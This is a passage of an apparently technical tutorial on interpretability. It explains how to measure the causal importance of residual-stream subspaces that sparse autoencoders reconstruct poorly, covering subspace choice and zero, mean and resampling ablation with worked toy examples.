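# Measuring the causal importance of residual-stream subspaces that sparse dictionaries miss

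## What a sparse dictionary leaves out, and what it means to test its importance

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from those before it. At every token position, it maintains a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it, so the vector at any depth is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey). Below, x stands for this vector at the layer under study. Its length, d, is 768 in GPT-2 small and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B.

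Interpretability researchers would like to read x as a list of the features that the model has computed. Single coordinates are a poor guide, because models appear to pack more features into x than it has coordinates, each along its own direction, with the directions overlapping. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, looked for those directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to copy x while using few of its hidden units at a time. In the form now usual, an encoder turns x into a long vector z of non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder computes the reconstruction

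x̂ = Dz + b

where the columns of D are the learned directions and b is a constant offset. D is the sparse dictionary. One entry of z together with its column of D is a latent. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, uses that word to keep the learned directions apart from the concepts that the model is supposed to represent. Cunningham and colleagues trained their SAE to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the size of z. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z, a design called TopK.

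An SAE's reconstruction x̂ of an activation x is never exact. The difference, e = x − x̂, is called the SAE error, and it can be large. On the prompts used in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22.

The usual measure of how much this omission affects the model's predictions is next-token cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, and a perplexity of 20 is equivalent to guessing uniformly among 20 tokens. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a public page on one Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents, lists a cross-entropy of 2.94 nats for the intact model (perplexity 18.9) and 3.05 nats when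 x̂ replaces x at layer 12 (perplexity 21.1). The increase of 0.11 nats multiplies perplexity by e^0.11, a rise of about 12%. Some papers report cross-entropy and others perplexity, and ratios on one scale do not carry over to the other. For example, doubling the intact model's cross-entropy would multiply its perplexity by about 19.

### Three things that go by the name "missed"

The plainest reading of "the part of the residual stream that a dictionary misses" is the error vector e, which differs at every token and generally has components in all d dimensions. It is far from random, though. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map from x to e and found that it explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. They infer that the SAE mostly fails to learn some large linear subspaces.

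A dictionary can also reconstruct a component almost perfectly without giving a compact or repeatable description of it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the first principal component of the activations (PC1), the direction along which x varies most. PC1 held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of their ten models because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Their TopK dictionaries reconstructed PC1 so well that error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. But five of the ten dictionaries had no single latent closely aligned with PC1. Each of the ten had between 38 and 106 latents that pointed partly along PC1 and jointly reconstructed it, and retraining with a different random seed produced a different set. At tokens with massive activations in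 GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents had some alignment with PC1. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, similarly describe a rank-24 component they learned in Gemma-2-2B as redundantly encoded by sparse dictionaries.

The remaining usage concerns dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens although training is supposed to prevent it. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, use a threshold of 10% of tokens. They took the subspace spanned by the dense latents of an SAE at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, set the activations inside it to zero, and trained a new SAE on the remaining activations. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead zeroed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE had dense latents as before.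 Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, so the density comes from the activations and is not an accident of training. The original dictionary does capture this subspace but fails to break it into sparse parts. Many of the dense latents form pairs with nearly opposite directions, which cover the positive and negative halves of one line.

The three overlap only partly. Some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues catalogued reconstruct the leading principal components, while others track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph. A direction such as PC1 may contain nearly all of the variance but hardly any of the error.

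A projector makes the distinction exact. Choose r directions of unit length at right angles to each other, put them in the columns of a matrix U, and set P = UUᵀ. Then Px is the part of x inside the chosen subspace and (I − P)x is the rest. Since x = x̂ + e, the activation splits as

x = Px̂ + Pe + (I − P)x.

Take a residual stream of three numbers, with the first coordinate as the subspace. Let x = (10, 2, 1) and let the dictionary return x̂ = (9.5, 1.2, 1), so that e = (0.5, 0.8, 0). The three terms are then (9.5, 0, 0), (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 1). Setting the first coordinate of x to zero removes 10 units, of which the dictionary had captured 9.5, or 95%. A jump in the loss would therefore not show that the dictionary misses something vital. Most of the error is in the second coordinate, which this experiment doesn't change.

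### Why reconstruction scores cannot settle importance

The common score for a dictionary is the fraction of variance unexplained, E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the mean activation and E averages over tokens. Each direction enters this score in proportion to its variance. Delisle and Tan write it as a weighted average: if PC1 holds a share w₁ of the variance, then

FVU(total) = w₁ · FVU(PC1) + (1 − w₁) · FVU(outside PC1).

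In Qwen-2.5-7B, the directions outside PC1 hold only about 0.11% of the variance. The dictionary left 33% of that unexplained, which is about 0.04% of the total variance, so the overall score was 99.96% of variance explained. Correcting the score for PC1 gives a fairer measure of the reconstruction, but it still doesn't show which directions the later layers use.

Two experiments on GPT-2 show that a direction's variance can be a poor guide to how much the model uses it. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the eight directions of greatest variance at blocks 3 to 8, about 95% of the variance, and perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441, a 4.3-nat increase in loss. Keeping 256 directions, about 99.9% of the variance, still gave a perplexity of 145. The model therefore depends on the low-variance remainder, but the experiment doesn't test whether it also needs the top directions,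 because Salfati kept them. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) studied the final layer, where two directions hold 90% of the variance. Removing the variation along those two while keeping their mean did not worsen prediction on a held-out passage. Quemy also shifted the final activation by equal amounts along different directions. Shifts along the eight directions of greatest variance changed the output distribution by 0.12 nats (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ), compared with 0.56 for random directions and 6.0 for the eight directions to which the output is most sensitive.

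Salfati summarizes importance as variance × sensitivity, which is a fair reminder that variance is only one factor but does not work as a formula. Salfati also reports that sensitivity to small noise is roughly equal across all 768 directions, so the formula would make importance follow variance, contrary to the main result. Quemy tested a more careful version, a second-order estimate that weights the variance in each direction by the sensitivity of the output. It predicted that about 128 well-chosen directions would bring GPT-2 within 15% of its intact perplexity, but the model needed 384 to 512. Quemy attributes the gap to rare tokens, which have little effect on an average but on which the model does much worse when their directions are removed. Since an estimate built for this purpose was off by a factor of three or four, there is little alternative to measuring importance by changing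 the activation and running the rest of the model.

### Removal and restoration

Removal and restoration are the two basic ways to test a subspace's importance, and they answer different questions. Removal starts from the intact model. The experimenter replaces the part of the activation x inside the subspace with a value a that does not depend on the current input, such as zero or a mean, and runs the later layers on the result. If the loss rises, the model was relying on that component. Restoration starts from a model already running on the dictionary's reconstruction x̂. The experimenter adds back the part of the reconstruction error inside the subspace and measures how much of the loss increase caused by using x̂ goes away. This tests whether the dictionary's error in that subspace is responsible for the increase.

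L(v) is the cross-entropy when the vector v replaces x at the chosen layer and the rest of the forward pass runs unchanged. Five such losses are enough for nearly every measurement of this kind. The right-hand column continues the example above.

| Loss | What the later layers receive | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| L(x) | The intact activation | (10, 2, 1) |
| L(x̂) | The dictionary's reconstruction | (9.5, 1.2, 1) |
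| L(x̂ + Pe) | The reconstruction, with the error inside the subspace restored | (10, 1.2, 1) |
| L(x̂ + (I − P)e) | The reconstruction, with the error outside the subspace restored | (9.5, 2, 1) |
| L(x − P(x − a)) | The activation, with a in place of x inside the subspace | (0, 2, 1) if a is zero; (9, 2, 1) if a is a mean of (9, 1, 0) |

The damage from removal is L(x − P(x − a)) − L(x). The gain from restoration is L(x̂) − L(x̂ + Pe), out of a total loss increase of L(x̂) − L(x) from splicing in the reconstruction. The fourth loss, L(x̂ + (I − P)e), also measures the effect of having the dictionary's error only inside the subspace of an otherwise intact activation, because x̂ + (I − P)e equals x − Pe.

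Removal and restoration can easily give different results. Removing a direction like PC1, which the model may need and the dictionary copies well, can severely damage the model's performance, while restoring it gains almost nothing because Pe is tiny. Restoration can also detect a problem that removal misses. A model may tolerate having the value along some direction replaced with its mean, but still go wrong when the dictionary writes a value there that never occurs in ordinary text.

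Engels and colleagues ran a restoration experiment, though not on a low-rank subspace. They split e into the part that their linear map predicted from x and the remainder, and added each part separately to x̂ at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Each part recovered cross-entropy roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps recovering slightly more. Size is therefore a reasonable first guess at the importance of a large, mixed piece of the error. I would not apply it to a few selected directions, because their effects may not be proportional to their size.

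Each test result applies only to the layer, text, replacement value and outcome measure used. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component (PC1) held 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 of Pythia-1.4B, but 11% at the last layer. The choice of tokens can matter as much. Leaving out the first position of each text cut PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, while in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. An average over tokens can also hide differences between them. When Quemy compressed GPT-2's final activation, eight numbers were enough to preserve the predictions at 34% of tokens, but 39% of tokens needed more than 128.

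What removing a coordinate deletes depends on the value that replaces it. If the coordinate is huge and nearly constant, replacing it with zero deletes both its large mean and the small variation around that mean, while replacing it with the mean deletes only the variation. Quemy uses this difference to reconcile the harmless deletions in GPT-2 with earlier work in which zeroing massive activations destroyed the model. Zeroing a large component also changes the scale of everything else, because a normalisation layer rescales x before it enters each block.

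Cross-entropy reflects only changes that reach the output. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) states as a proposition that if W is the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores, a change δ moves the scores by Wδ, so a large δ along directions that W maps close to zero has almost no effect on perplexity or benchmark accuracy. The argument is weaker at earlier layers, because later blocks can carry such a change into directions that do affect the scores. Other measures may also depend on far fewer directions than cross-entropy does. Using the same middle layer of GPT-2, Quemy could predict the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of the model's uncertainty, fairly well from six coordinates (R² = 0.72), but needed about 384 to keep perplexity within 15% of the intact model's.

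## Choosing the subspace to test

Removal and restoration both require a projector P = UUᵀ, and the result depends on which directions go into U. The table lists six starting points, each ranking directions by a different criterion.

| Starting point | Computation | Directions come first if they have |
|---|---|---|
| Activations x | Top r eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of x | The most variance |
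| SAE error e | Top r eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of e | The most error |
| Linearly predictable error | Fit e ≈ Mx + c by least squares, then take the top r eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of Mx | The most error that a linear map can predict |
| Dense latents | Collect the decoder directions of latents active on, say, more than 10% of tokens, then orthonormalise | Frequently active latents |
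| Parallel bottleneck | Train a rank-r linear map BA beside the dictionary, then orthonormalise the columns of B | The most use to the joint reconstruction |
| Downstream Jacobian J | Top r eigenvectors of the average of JᵀJ | The largest effect on the output per unit of change |

### Directions from the activations and the error

The principal components of x are the easiest directions to compute. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean of five million activations and took the leading eigenvector (PC1) of the covariance matrix of the first 50,000. Principal components suit removal experiments because they hold most of the variation that the later layers receive. They can be nearly useless for restoration experiments if the dictionary already reproduces them well, as Delisle and Tan's dictionaries did with PC1 almost perfectly.

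The principal components of the error e are the natural choice for restoration, since no other subspace of the same rank contains more of the error's variance. However, they are specific to one dictionary, while the principal components of x depend only on the model and the text.

Engels and colleagues found the linearly predictable part of the dictionary's error e by regressing e on the activation x. They ran 300 texts of 1,024 tokens through each model, dropped the first 200 positions of each text, fitted a linear map M on 150,000 of the remaining activations, and tested it on the other 97,000. They call Mx the linear error and e − Mx the nonlinear error. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the nonlinear error stayed about constant as the dictionaries grew wider at a fixed number of active latents. Wider dictionaries therefore mainly reduced the linear error, which makes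 it a plausible place to look for directions that a given dictionary has not yet learned.

Engels and colleagues used the whole of Mx, whose rank can be as high as d. The eigenvector step in the table is added here to pick out a low-rank part, but a small r may not capture much of Mx even when the linear fit is good. The fit can also succeed simply because the dictionary shrinks its input. A dictionary that returned 0.9x would have an error of 0.1x, which a linear map predicts perfectly, and the leading directions of Mx would just be the principal components of x. Engels and colleagues checked for shrinkage and found that it did not account for most of their result.

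### Directions from dense latents and from a trained bottleneck

The main evidence for using dense latents is a retraining experiment by Sun and colleagues at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B. After they removed the dense-latent subspace, new dictionaries learned almost no dense latents. They trained these TopK dictionaries on a billion tokens of web text and measured how often each latent fired over 100 million tokens from another corpus. The number of dense latents levelled off within about the first 100,000 training steps in every run, so longer training would probably not have changed the result.

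The number of dense latents in the public Gemma Scope dictionary at the same layer indicates how large such a subspace is. Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents that promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter. These made up 20% of the dense latents, which implies a total of about 105 out of 16,384 latents.

The control removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, but it did not match the rank or variance of the dense latents' subspace. Because dense latents mostly come in nearly opposite pairs, 105 of them may span little more than half as many substantial dimensions. The ordinary latents would probably span more dimensions and capture less variance. Removing the same number of top principal components would have been a harder test, because it would have shown whether high variance alone produces dense latents.

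Still, the result suggests that the dense-latent subspace contains nearly all of the dense component. However, Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features. If so, projecting out their span also removes sparse information.

Deng and colleagues learn the subspace by training a linear bottleneck in parallel with an ordinary sparse dictionary. A matrix A with r rows maps x to r numbers, and a matrix B with r columns maps them back, so the full reconstruction is BAx plus the dictionary's output. The r numbers need not be sparse and can vary on every token. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a bottleneck of rank 24 reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84% at matched sparsity. It absorbed the top principal components and the outlier dimensions, which are single coordinates with unusually large values.

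Delisle and Tan's "bypass" is a simpler version with a fixed direction. It subtracts the PC1 component from the centred activation, trains the dictionary on the rest, then adds the component back. The bypass has rank one, and the experimenter knows the projector in advance.

### From a set of directions to a projector

The formula P = UUᵀ assumes unit-length directions at right angles, and the decoder directions of dense latents violate this badly. For example, if x = (10, 2) and two latents have opposite directions, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), then the matrix D′ with these directions as columns gives D′D′ᵀx = (20, 0), because each latent contributes (10, 0). Subtracting this from x gives (−10, 2), which reverses the first component instead of removing it. Orthonormalising first reduces the pair to the single direction (1, 0), and the edit then correctly gives (0, 2).

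Pairs in a real dictionary are not exactly opposite. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (−0.995, 0.1). Together they span the whole plane, so a standard orthonormalisation returns both axes and the projector removes all of x, including the second coordinate, even though neither latent has much weight on it. A singular value decomposition of the matrix of decoder directions gives singular values of 1.41 and 0.07, and the experimenter can keep only the directions whose singular values are above a stated cut-off. The rank r is then the number of directions kept, which can be much smaller than the number of latents.

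A trained bottleneck raises a different issue, since BA is not in general a projector. If the bottleneck had to minimise squared error on centred activations by itself, the best BA would be the projector onto the top r principal components. When a sparse dictionary shares the work, nothing forces this. BA may shrink the component it copies, and A may read from directions other than those B writes to. For example, let

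A = (0.8, 0.3) and B = (1, 0)ᵀ.

For x = (10, 2), the bottleneck reads 0.8 · 10 + 0.3 · 2 = 8.6 and writes (8.6, 0). There are now three reasonable ways to "remove the bottleneck's component", with three different results:

- Subtracting BAx gives (1.4, 2).
- Projecting out the direction that B writes to gives (0, 2).
- Projecting out the direction that A reads from gives about (0.58, −1.53).

Subtraction also leaves some information in the first coordinate, which becomes 0.2x₁ − 0.3x₂. This value still varies with the input and now depends on the second coordinate too. For x = (10, −6), it is 3.8.

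Subtracting BAx tests the bottleneck's contribution to the reconstruction, while orthonormalising the columns of B and projecting them out tests the subspace the bottleneck writes to. A comparison between the bottleneck and principal components should use the same kind of edit for both. Deng and colleagues report that removing the absorbed component raised cross-entropy 7.5-fold, compared with 2.8-fold for removing the nearly identical subspace of the top 24 principal components. If the two removals were different kinds of edit, that could account for part of the gap.

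### Why variance misleads the choice

Ranking directions by variance favours whatever is largest, and so does the usual reconstruction score. The identity given earlier, which splits this score into a part for PC1 and a part for everything else, follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Let P project onto PC1. Since Pe and (I − P)e are at right angles, ‖e‖² = ‖Pe‖² + ‖(I − P)e‖². Averaging over tokens and dividing by the total variance V = E‖x − x̄‖² gives

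FVU(total) = E‖Pe‖² / V + E‖(I − P)e‖² / V.

PC1 has variance w₁V, and the other directions together have (1 − w₁)V. If we express each error as a fraction of the variance in its own part of the space, the two terms become w₁ · FVU(PC1) and (1 − w₁) · FVU(outside PC1).

The same derivation works for any projector, with w as the subspace's share of the variance. If the dictionary reproduces PC1 almost perfectly, the first term is negligible, and the unexplained fraction outside PC1 is 1/(1 − w₁) times the total unexplained fraction. For Qwen-2.5-7B this factor is about 890, which explains how the overall score can be near-perfect while 33% of the variance outside PC1 is left unexplained.

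The ratio of the two scores varies widely across public dictionaries. Delisle and Tan found a median of 98.8 for Qwen Scope, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. Preprocessing explains part of the difference. OpenAI's dictionaries centre each token's activation and rescale it to a standard size. For one of them, the ratio was 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones. Principal components from the two spaces can differ just as much, so experimenters should take the basis from the space they will edit.

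Variance is also a poor guide to how many dimensions the subspace should have. A common rule is to keep enough principal components to reach 95% of the variance. This rule would select a single direction in five of the models for which Delisle and Tan give PC1 shares: Qwen-2.5-7B (99.9%), GPT-2 (97.0%), Llama-3.1-8B (96.9%), Pythia-1.4B (96.4%) and Pythia-6.9B (95.7%). It would select more in Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 holds 78%, but this difference reflects how extreme the largest activations are, not how many directions the model uses.

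### Directions to which the output is sensitive

The subspace can be chosen using derivatives of the output instead of variance. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the token scores (logits) with respect to x. A small change δ in x moves the logits by Jδ, and the squared length of that movement is δᵀJᵀJδ. Averaging JᵀJ over many inputs and taking the leading eigenvectors therefore gives the directions along which a small change moves the logits most.

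*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) defines a layer's causal dimensionality as the effective rank of this average matrix. Effective rank is a soft count of the large eigenvalues. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after they are scaled to sum to one, so k equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of k. Sarkar and Deka judged that the matrix would take too much computation, so they estimated its rank indirectly. They took dictionaries of seven widths, scored each latent by gradient times activation, counted the latents that scored above a fixed threshold, and fitted the counts with a curve that levels off as width increases.

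At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the curve levelled off at about 1,990 of 2,304 dimensions. The 95% bootstrap interval ran from 545 to 5,130, well above the maximum of 2,304, and Sarkar and Deka treat the estimate as an order of magnitude. They also counted 328 causally active latents in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, but the counts match because they set the threshold in each model to select the top 2% of 16,384 latents. The larger drawback for choosing a subspace is that their procedure estimates the number of dimensions but doesn't give their directions. A way to get directions with less compute is to draw a random vector u with one independent standard normal entry per logit and compute g = Jᵀu, which takes one backward pass. The average of ggᵀ over many draws converges to the average of JᵀJ.

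*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) gives a much lower count. For the map from the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B to the final residual stream, the effective rank was 6.7 out of 4,096, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. The earlier estimate was for a different model, layer and output, so the two don't directly conflict. Averaging could also explain some of the difference, because the average of JᵀJ has a high rank if each input has only a few sensitive directions but these vary between inputs. A few very large singular values are enough to make the effective rank low, so the remaining directions could still affect the output.

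Apart from the last normalisation, J at the final layer is the unembedding W, the matrix that produces the logits, so ranking directions by JᵀJ there is the same as ranking them by the singular values of W. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced the activation's component in them with its mean over separate texts. In ten models of up to 8 billion parameters, this moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but raised the average next-token loss several times as much.

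This is because logit distance counts every token in the vocabulary equally, while a prediction depends on the few plausible ones. Xu compares the squared distance D = ‖δℓ‖², where δℓ is the change in the logits, with F = ½ Var_p(δℓ), half the variance of the logit changes weighted by each token's predicted probability. For small changes, F approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. If the model is evenly split between "cup" and "glass", raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. The same change to two very improbable tokens also gives D = 2ε², but F is close to zero. Xu found that the leading candidates differ from each other along the bottom 5% of directions much more than tokens across the whole vocabulary do.

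Results varied considerably around the average. The total change in the prediction exceeded that of random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. Xu also studied only the final layer. Still, the result is a good reason to weight the Jacobian by probability. In the random-vector method above, this requires only drawing a token from the model's own predicted distribution and using the gradient of its log-probability as g. Xu ranks directions by the expected F from actually removing each one, which also accounts for how far the activations vary. Deleting the 10% or 20% of directions ranked lowest by this measure raised the loss less than random deletion in all ten models, whereas deleting those with the smallest singular values raised it more.

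Directions with small singular values can still have high variance. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied the same bottom 5% in Llama 2. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early layer writes a vector with a very large norm at the first token, almost entirely inside this subspace. Attention heads at later tokens use it as a sink for attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Filtering the subspace out of the first token alone sharply increased the loss. Cancedda then swapped the filtered components between texts instead of removing them. The swap leaves the first token unchanged, because it is the same in every text, and the bottom 5% no longer stood out. At layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, Sun and colleagues found that about 40% of the dense latents align with the ten directions of smallest singular value. Some directions therefore have dense activations that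 are very large at certain tokens, but little direct effect on the logits.

All these derivatives describe small changes, but removing a component such as PC1 is a very large change, so the derivatives are useful only for proposing a subspace to test.

### Rank, held-out text and the choice of tokens

No variance threshold gives a trustworthy rank, so the safest course is to measure the effect at several ranks, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and report the whole curve. Subspaces built from eigenvectors are nested, so each increase in rank shows what the added directions contribute, but subspaces from bottlenecks trained at different ranks may not be nested. Each rank also needs its own control, because removing more dimensions tends to do more damage regardless of which dimensions are removed. Xu compares each subspace with eight random ones of equal rank, and in the main comparison also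 rescales the random changes to equal length.

Picking the rank or basis with the largest effect and then reporting that effect on the same text will overstate it. Delisle and Tan used separate sets of Wikipedia articles for calibration (about 65,000 tokens), ranking and validation (about 33,000 each). Xu computed means on 512 documents and measured effects on 1,024 others. Splitting by document is stricter than splitting by token. Engels and colleagues drew their training activations at random from the pool, so neighbouring tokens from one text could end up on both sides of the split, which may make the regression look slightly better than it would on new text.

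A few tokens can determine PC1. Suppose each text has 128 tokens, and the first has a value of 1,000 along some direction while all the others have a value of zero. The variance along that direction is (1/128) · (127/128) · 1,000², or about 7,750. If the variance in all other directions adds up to 250, this direction holds 97% of the total, though it only separates the first token from the rest.

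Leaving out the first position is not always enough. It removes PC1's dominance in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Qwen-2.5-7B, as the earlier comparison showed. Filtering activations by norm is more reliable. In their evaluation of Qwen Scope, Delisle and Tan removed activations whose norm was more than 5, 10 or 20 times the median. Each cut-off removed only about 0.8% of the activations, but the ratio between the two reconstruction scores fell from 92–220 to about 1.03.

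However, filtering out tokens changes what the experiment tests. Engels and colleagues used only positions after 200, and a basis fitted to such data could miss the first-token component that Cancedda found later tokens depend on. Researchers should therefore report separately which tokens they used to fit the basis, which tokens' activations they edited, and which tokens they averaged the loss over.

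### Comparing two candidate subspaces

Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align. If U₁ and U₂ are orthonormal bases for the subspaces, the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of these angles. A cosine of 1 means the subspaces share a direction, and a cosine of 0 means one subspace contains a direction orthogonal to all of the other. For example, the plane of the first and second coordinate axes and the plane of the first and third have principal angles of 0° and 90°. The mean squared cosine summarizes the overlap in one number. For two random subspaces of rank r in a d-dimensional space, it is r/d on average, or about 1% for rank 24 in Gemma-2-2B.

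Sun and colleagues used the median angle to compare dense-latent subspaces across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, with a density threshold of 20% of tokens. Layers 0 to 4 largely shared one subspace, layers 10 to 22 largely shared another, and the last few layers differed from both. Random sets of 100 non-dense latents gave median angles near 90° for every pair of layers. A basis from layer 12 may therefore be a fair candidate at layer 20 but would be a poor one at layer 25.

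The median angle and mean squared cosine can hide an important difference between subspaces. If two subspaces of rank 24 share 23 directions and differ completely in one, their median angle is 0° and their mean squared cosine is 96%, even if the model depends on the direction they don't share. Small angles also matter when a component is very large. In the example with a first-token value of 1,000, projecting out a direction tilted by 1° from the true one leaves a remainder of length 17. That is about as large as the variation among ordinary tokens, which typically lie about 16 from the mean.

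## Removing the subspace: zero, mean and resampling ablation

Given a projector P, every removal experiment makes the same edit with a different replacement value a:

x′ = x − P(x − a) = (I − P)x + Pa.

Only the component Pa of the replacement vector a affects the result, so ablating a subspace of rank r requires choosing r numbers. The usual choices are zero, the mean over all tokens (the global mean), the mean at the same token position, the value from another text (resampling), and a constant trained to minimize the loss (optimal ablation).

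Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways such an edit can raise the loss. Deletion removes information about the text that the original value carried to the later layers. What they call spoofing inserts false information. The new value may make the later layers process the text as if it were a different one, or it may be inconsistent with the rest of the activation, producing a state that never arose in training. They call an ablation total if a is statistically independent of the input. A different constant for each position still qualifies, because it is the same for every text. All total ablations delete everything the subspace holds about the current text, so any difference between their losses comes from what they insert.

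A toy model shows how large the difference can be. Its texts have four tokens, and after each of the last three it predicts "is" or "are". Half of the texts have a singular subject and half a plural one. The subspace is the first coordinate of x. This coordinate is 40 at the first token of every text, and at the three later tokens it is 12 in singular texts and 4 in plural ones. The later layers set the log-odds of "is" to this coordinate minus 6. The table gives the average loss in nats over those three predictions.

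| Replacement | Value of a | x′ for a singular text with x = (12, 2, 1) | Log-odds of "is" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (12, 2, 1) | 6 if singular, −2 if plural | 0.06 |
| Zero | 0 | (0, 2, 1) | −6 | 3.00 |
| Global mean | 16 | (16, 2, 1) | 10 | 5.00 |
| Position mean | 8 | (8, 2, 1) | 2 | 1.13 |
| Resampling | 12 or 4 | (12, 2, 1) or (4, 2, 1) | 6 or −2 | 2.06 |
| Optimal constant | 6 | (6, 2, 1) | 0 | 0.69 |

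In every row after the first, the ablation removes the same single fact, whether the subject is singular. The loss still ranges from 0.69, the loss for an even guess between two words, to 5.00.

### Zero and the two means

Zero ablation removes the whole component, including any part that is the same for every text. It tests whether the model would still work if nothing had ever written to the subspace. However, zero isn't necessarily neutral. In the toy model, it leads to a confident prediction of "are" because the later layers are tuned to values around 6. Li and Janson point out that zero would be neutral in a network trained with dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of the network during training, because later layers would learn to treat a zero as a missing value. But retraining with dropout would produce a different model from the one under study.

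Replacing the component with its global mean preserves its average level and removes all variation between tokens, whether from the text or the position. The result shows whether the model depends on variation in the subspace at all. In the toy model, the global mean is (40 + 8 + 8 + 8)/4 = 16, a value that no token has. The extreme value at one position pulls the mean far from the usual values at the other three, and the loss is even higher than with zero ablation.

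Position-mean ablation sets the subspace at each position to its average there, which removes only the differences between texts at that position. It tests whether the subspace carries information about the specific text. In the toy model, it changes nothing at the first token. At later tokens it inserts 8, which still favours "is" because singular subjects move the coordinate further from 6 than plural ones do.

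A position mean can leak information if few texts reach that position. Li and Janson had this problem with prompts of unequal length, where the mean at the last position of the longest prompt is that prompt's own value. They averaged over 20,000 samples and pooled all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards. Cutting all texts to the same length avoids the problem, provided the experimenter computes the means on different texts from those used for the loss.

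### Resampling from another text

Resampling takes the component from a donor, a token in another randomly chosen text:

x′ = (I − P)x + Px_donor.

Resampling ablation deletes the same information as position-mean ablation, but it also inserts specific information from a different text, which may be wrong for the current one. It measures how well the model predicts when the subspace holds realistic but mismatched values.

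All r coordinates should come from one donor token. Suppose a subspace of rank two only ever holds (5, 5) or (−5, −5). Drawing each coordinate from a separate donor gives (5, −5) or (−5, 5) half of the time, and the model never produces either pair. The result would also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating the axes by 45° turns the same activations into (7.1, 0) and (−7.1, 0), and separate draws then give only pairs that do occur. A joint draw gives the same result in any basis because it uses only P. It is still needed when the axes are principal components, since these are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. For example, if the activations are (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, −10) equally often, the coordinates have zero correlation, but half of all separate draws give a pair that never occurs.

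Even a joint draw breaks the relation between the subspace and the rest of the activation. Li and Janson argue that nearly every edit inside a network does this, because the network's components almost determine one another. A later section describes the separate tests needed to tell whether the resulting activation is unnatural enough to explain the damage.

The donor token should also come from the same position as the token it replaces. In the toy model, a donor from a random position is a first token a quarter of the time. The first token's value of 40 produces an average loss of 17, which raises the overall loss from 2.06 to 5.80. Li and Janson draw one donor text for each input and copy each position from the same position in the donor, padding the donor on the left if it is too short. Using one donor text throughout also keeps the inserted values consistent with each other across tokens.

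Matching donors by position is not enough if an unusual value can appear at different positions. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that massive activations in Mistral-7B appear at the first full stop instead of the first token when a text has no beginning-of-sequence token. A donor matched by index could then place a massive value on an ordinary word, or an ordinary value on the full stop. Adding the beginning-of-sequence token moves the massive activations to the start and solves the problem for that model. Otherwise, the experimenter can match donors by whether they carry a massive activation, but the ablation then leaves that information in.

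With several donors per input, the result depends on when you average. Averaging the donors' values before running the model is equivalent to using the position mean, which raises the loss by 1.13 in the toy model. Averaging the predicted probabilities over donors gives an increase of 0.70, because the errors partly cancel before the loss is computed. Only averaging the losses gives the resampling result of 2.06. Delisle and Tan used 16 draws per latent when they resampled single latents, and the spread between draws shows whether that is enough.

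### Why a plausible value can cost more than a mean

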